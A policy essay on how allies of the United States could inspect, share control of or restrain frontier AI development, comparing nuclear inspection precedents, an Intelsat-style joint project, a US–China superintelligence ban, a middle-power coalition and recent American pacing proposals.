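Allied governments already clear some of each other's officials and scientists to see secret material. A small cleared team could examine projects that Washington would never open to an international agency. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see valuable secrets could live on site and have limited contact with home until the secrets are out of date, which might take only months in a fast-moving field. Allies might not need to go that far, but a trusted partner's team can include a spy, as in the case of Klaus Fuchs.

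#### Testing institutes

The national AI testing institutes are the most developed channel between allies. In April Britain said it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from Britain's tests of Mythos. The American testing centre, CAISI, has a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and data confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. The American and British institutes could therefore end up using the same tools, which would make it easier for them to accept each other's results.

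But British access to American models is voluntary, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without granting it. In September several American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the laboratories have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. Allies could ask to see the audits, a much smaller request than sending their own inspectors, but they would then be relying on auditors whom the companies had chosen and paid.

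#### Commercial secrets

American and allied companies compete for the same customers, so an American developer might accept British government testers but refuse anyone with ties to a European competitor. Methods that reveal only a yes or no answer are therefore as useful between allies as between adversaries. They could also make it easier for the United States to share more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that deals to share sensitive AI information or resources are about as verifiable as similar deals in the past. The main limit is whether the sharing country can tolerate the risk of misuse.

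#### Reluctance to inspect friends

Asking for an inspection implies distrust, and a government that fears abandonment has a strong reason not to offend its protector. The allies that most need inspections may therefore be reluctant to request them. Regular inspections of every member would be less insulting than a special request. They would also benefit the United States, which wants to know that chips and model weights in allied countries are not reaching China. The weaker allies would give up little, because they have few large data centres to inspect.

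An ally would also need a way to respond if it found a violation. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and even attacks. Most of these would be useless or unthinkable for a country that American troops protect, but such a country could withhold chip equipment, publish its findings or appeal to Congress. These responses are strongest while Washington still needs allied help, so checks that took five years to build might come too late.

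### What nuclear inspection teaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for more than sixty years. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find, and use seals and cameras that show signs of tampering. They also check the design of a plant during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. All of these methods could work in a data centre.

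The IAEA judges its success by whether it can detect the loss of a set quantity of nuclear material, and it has to inspect often enough to do so in time. For plutonium, that quantity is eight kilograms, roughly what a country might need for its first bomb. Compute is the closest equivalent for AI, but the amount that matters falls as algorithms improve, so a limit on compute would need regular revision, a problem nuclear inspectors have not had. Counting also would not reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws another parallel with chemical weapons inspections, which also cover ingredients with peaceful uses.

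Iraq showed the danger of checking only what a country declares. IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s, but discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to ask for information and visit undeclared places. Baker and colleagues note that it still often learns of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably miss a secret project without similar help.

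Nuclear inspections give more reason to think that allies would accept being checked. Since the late 1950s, inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, have checked civilian nuclear material in allied countries, including France and Germany. Japan accepts some of the most extensive IAEA inspections in the world. Because these inspections are routine, countries don't treat them as accusations. They have also uncovered problems. In 2004, after South Korea accepted wider IAEA inspection powers, it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

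In all these cases, though, the strongest member of the alliance was helping to check the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept inspections. In 1967 West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites too, except those with direct national security significance. Allies could cite this offer as a precedent when asking Washington to accept AI inspections, but the same exception would exclude the projects they have most reason to fear.

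## Treaties and joint projects

Allies could write inspections, access and limits on power into a single agreement, and they have good reason to do so before anyone knows which country will lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it developed superintelligence first. Both might sign because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason to share.

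### Agreeing before anyone has won

A guaranteed share is attractive if a country's first gains matter more to it than later ones. If the benefit grows as the square root of a country's share, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20.

On the same assumption, a country with a chance *p* of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above *p*². The table shows the smallest shares that a leader and a single rival should accept, and how much is left to bargain over.

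| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most allies have almost no chance of winning by themselves, so they would have to offer help instead. Suppose the United States had a 60% chance of winning alone and a 70% chance with allied chip equipment and data centres. If the value of a share of the gains rises with its square root, the United States could promise its allies up to about 27% without being worse off than if it acted alone, since 0.7 × √0.73 is about 0.6. But once the United States had won, their help would be worth nothing to it.

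The bargain depends on how leaders value power. If a government valued every extra share of power equally, an 80% chance of winning all of it would be worth as much as a guaranteed 80% share, so the government would have no reason to bargain. Signing early also does not solve the commitment problem, because the winner could still break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, even with help from superintelligence.

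### Four designs

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Forethought proposes a project with shared votes, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a ban on superintelligence, to be led by the United States and China. A fourth proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition against superintelligence without waiting for either country.

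| Design | Who holds the model weights | Who decides | Who may leave | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led partnership | The project, and perhaps licensed organisations in allied countries | The United States, after consulting allies | Any member | Allies can object or withdraw |
| Intelsat model | Each founding member holds an encrypted part | Members, with 52% of votes for the United States | Countries outside keep basic access if they train no frontier models | Founders can use kill switches; offenders lose AI trade |
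| US–China ban | Owners keep existing models | The United States and China, each with a veto | Any party, with 12 months' notice and without its large chip clusters | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Middle-power coalition | Members build no superintelligence | Members, acting together | Unsettled; perhaps with heavy penalties | Trade limits, then isolation, then claims of self-defence |

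### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes the F-35 fighter programme as a model for a joint AI project. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and other allies helped pay for the aircraft and received contracts and technology according to their contributions, while the United States had first access. In the AI project, allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers to very large data centres in the United States, and American security agencies would guard the data centres.

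Allies could use the finished models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights and run them under monitoring. The US government could shut off a central service in an evening, as it did with Fable 5. Weights held in Tokyo would keep working after a dispute, although they would gradually become outdated.

Belfield ranks such a partnership above both private companies and a purely American government project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. Allies and investors would insist on seeing evidence before a risky training run, Belfield argues, so a reckless leader would find it harder to act alone. The partnership ranks second to a national project for security, because more countries would mean more chances for spies, and last for feasibility. It could also reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to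 one, which would concentrate power.

An ally's strongest objection is that it would have influence without control. The American government would make the decisions, and allies could complain or leave. Leaving is a real threat while the project needs Dutch machines or Japanese money, but much less so after the allies have paid and the data centres are running.

The F-35 programme shows the danger that the leading ally in a joint project can expel a partner. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member, from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and refused to deliver aircraft Turkey had already paid for. Washington had a serious security reason, since the Russian system might have gathered information about the aircraft.

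### Shared votes and the Intelsat precedent

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for joint AI research. Its members pool their money to build machines that none could easily afford alone, and each has one vote. This arrangement would suit small allies well. But particle physics has few military uses, and Belfield thinks this makes CERN a poor guide to frontier AI. The United States would probably not accept the same vote as Belgium in a project that could decide the balance of power.

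Intelsat is closer to an arrangement the United States has accepted. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, which had a substantial lead in communications satellites, founded the organisation in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and manage a global satellite system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

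Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted the unequal terms partly because the agreement required a renegotiation. The United States went through with the renegotiation, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its share of the votes at 40%. An American company also lost its role as manager.

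Intelsat is better evidence than most that a leading ally can keep a promise to give up control. But communications satellites could not give anyone a decisive advantage, and armed forces had their own systems. The United States also wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War. It lost much of that motive when the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An ally could reasonably conclude that the United States was generous for only about as long as the Cold War gave it a reason to be.

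#### Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

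The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the AI's basic values or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

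The two-thirds vote might protect allies less than it seems to. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the threshold alone. The allies' real protection would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. Forethought limits the allies' influence to a few decisions so that the project is acceptable to Washington and doesn't become too bureaucratic.

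Other safeguards are meant to keep the United States from seizing the project after it succeeded. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. However, chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so the encryption would protect stored copies better than copies already running in American data centres.

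Forethought thinks the United States might agree in order to share costs and secure its supply of chips. It also points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Allies could first form a coalition and then bargain with Washington together. Forethought also makes the more unusual suggestion that allies buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a joint project.

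The choice of founders would create resentment. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips. Taiwan could still apply for ordinary membership, but it might see its exclusion as a first step toward abandoning it. France would also have to join on lesser terms, although it has more military independence than most of the founders.

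The most serious problem is that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this in exchange for more control over AGI's development, including the ability to pause it. But if the safeguards failed at the critical moment, the allies would have helped the United States reach a decisive advantage faster. Forethought favours the project only tentatively, and counts concentration of power among its main worries.

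### Why a joint project could alarm outsiders

Sharing control among allies would not necessarily reassure other states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that seeks a monopoly on power to provoke retaliation from its rivals. Joint ownership by nine governments would give China little reason to fear a superintelligence less. If half the data centres were in allied countries, those countries could also become targets, so a project meant to protect them from domination would make entrapment more likely.

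Belfield replies that a joint project would make a surprise attack less likely, because the United States would struggle to persuade so many governments and companies to join one in secret. The project would also have to tell its members when large training runs would happen and what the risks were, and it could give China an edited version of this information. This is a good answer to the fear of a sudden attack. But Belfield also wants the partnership to have a clear lead and to keep the best chips from its adversaries, and China could object to falling permanently behind even if nobody planned to attack it.

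Forethought would offer outsiders more. Countries that did not train frontier models without permission would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China would have to trust that promise, much as American allies would have to trust Washington.

An earlier attempt at international control failed over a similar problem. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

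### A ban led by the United States and China

MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever owned it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose that all countries stop working towards it, for decades if necessary. They set limits by the number of operations used in training:

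- Above 10^24, the treaty would ban the training run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would report the run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, developers would need no approval.

Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 operations. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone secretly using a cluster just under the limit could not quickly train a forbidden model.

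The ban would do more than any joint project to reduce the fear of domination, because no country would get the superintelligence that might allow it. It would also reduce the danger of an uncontrolled AI. People could keep using existing models, including in hospitals and companies in allied countries.

But allies would have little say in how the treaty worked. Its Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, which could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would need a Chinese inspector's signature. A country that left the treaty would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, which for South Korea could mean giving up one of its most important industries.

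Enforcement would be just as unequal. Council decisions need the consent of both members, so the United States could block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A separate article would let any party take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and air strikes, against a project that threatened to create superintelligence. Japan could therefore legally attack an American data centre running such a project, but it would be very unlikely to attack the country that defends it.

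Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement by pointing to the two countries' actual power, and say the council could expand to include others with leverage over AI. Allies that supply chip equipment could demand a seat in exchange for their cooperation. They would need to do so before the treaty came into force, since either superpower could veto their membership afterwards.

The hardest objection is that the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that limits on training would not be enough once a model could do a large part of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people used existing models, which would be much more intrusive. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, so models may be close to that point or already past it.

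Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a training run of 10^24 operations could, after five years, achieve what takes about 240 times as many operations today. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

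### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers might also try to stop superintelligence without first persuading the United States or China. Under one proposal, an agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop exporting AI chips, equipment and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Any country could escape these limits by accepting inspections and joining.

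Members would increase the penalties as an outsider's research became more dangerous, moving from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would link each penalty to a red line in advance, and members would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation.

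American allies would find the population threshold harder to meet than the output threshold. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have roughly 30% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people. To bring the agreement into force, they would need India, or a group of large countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Many of these governments have no defence treaty with the United States, so American threats to withdraw protection would not affect them. They may also care more about getting AI cheaply than about stopping it.

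For allies, the greatest danger is that the coalition would break up the alliances that protect them. Germany would be claiming a possible right to use force against the country whose troops defend it. Long before any use of force, Washington could deal with members separately, perhaps by threatening to withdraw troops from one and offering another better access to AI. Supporters acknowledge this problem and suggest heavy penalties for members that defect. But to deter Japan or Poland, a penalty would have to be worse than losing American protection, and it is hard to imagine one that would be.

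Import restrictions would also hurt the members. If their banks and hospitals depended on American models, the members would be imposing on themselves something like the cut-off they feared from Washington. They could not keep the restrictions in place for long without Chinese or American open-weight models, or AI of their own.

Supporters reply that a government will be hard to bribe if it believes that superintelligence would end its independence even in the best case. This is plausible, but few allied governments seem to hold that belief yet. The coalition would also have to act early, because American or Chinese leaders who thought they were two years from a decisive advantage might accept almost any economic loss to reach it. Forethought advises middle powers to do nearly the opposite, helping the United States against China and asking for guarantees in return.

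### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Allies of the United States have long worried that it might settle with a rival at their expense, and it has recently begun regular talks with China about AI. Just before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the two would agree on little, which proved mostly right.

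The US and China agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they would also hold talks on superintelligence by November. By the end of that month, after another meeting in Shenzhen, they had agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

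After the September summit between Xi and Trump, the economist García Herrero (2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*) concluded that neither China nor the United States meant to slow down and that Europe was "not part of the conversation". But Stanciuc (2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*) reported that a State Department draft letter from August warned America's partners against joining Chinese AI initiatives alongside American ones.

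So far the talks have produced nothing that would make the allies' position permanent. A more immediate problem is that if an American model caused a serious accident, Beijing might hear about it through the new channel before Berlin or Tokyo did. Allies could ask Washington to send them every warning it sends to China, which would be easy to grant.

A more ambitious deal between the United States and China could be much worse for American allies. For example, the United States might promise China to keep its best models out of Japan and South Korea in return for limits on Chinese training. But a deal that restrained both superpowers would reduce the risk of war and of an uncontrolled AI, and it would protect allies from American as well as Chinese dominance. Allies therefore have more reason to demand a part in the talks than to oppose them.

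When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, American officials regularly consulted NATO allies in a special group. Five European countries that hosted the American missiles, or had agreed to host them, signed a separate agreement allowing Soviet inspectors to visit the bases. The United States needed their consent to carry out the treaty. An agreement to control AI chips would similarly need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

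### What the American pacing proposals would give allies

Leaders of American AI companies have proposed ways to slow their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

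The waiting period could help allies if they knew when it began. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, and governments could consult one another before the next jump in ability. If only American officials knew, allies would gain some safety but no influence. The best Chinese open-weight model recently trailed the frontier by 93 days, slightly longer than the wait would be, so Washington would probably want China to accept a similar rule. That would make the allies' place in talks with China more important.

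Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

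A published score would let an ally follow American progress without sending inspectors. But companies would calculate the scores themselves, and they might not publish them for secret government models. Kaplan, who released Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, warns that the measure is easy to game. Allied governments would have no role in an agreement among laboratories unless their testing institutes helped judge the safeguards.

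Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model.
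- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast abilities grow.

These powers would help allies if American regulators used them to stop a model that nobody could control, but they would also strengthen the department that cut allies off in June. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models unexpectedly harmed third parties, which might help a German hospital or a Japanese bank if American courts accepted claims from abroad. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and models could change greatly in that time.

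The political obstacles are considerable. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Allies could still ask Congress for two modest additions to any bill. The new regulator could share its test results with allied institutes, and it could notify allied governments before blocking a model that their hospitals and ministries already used.
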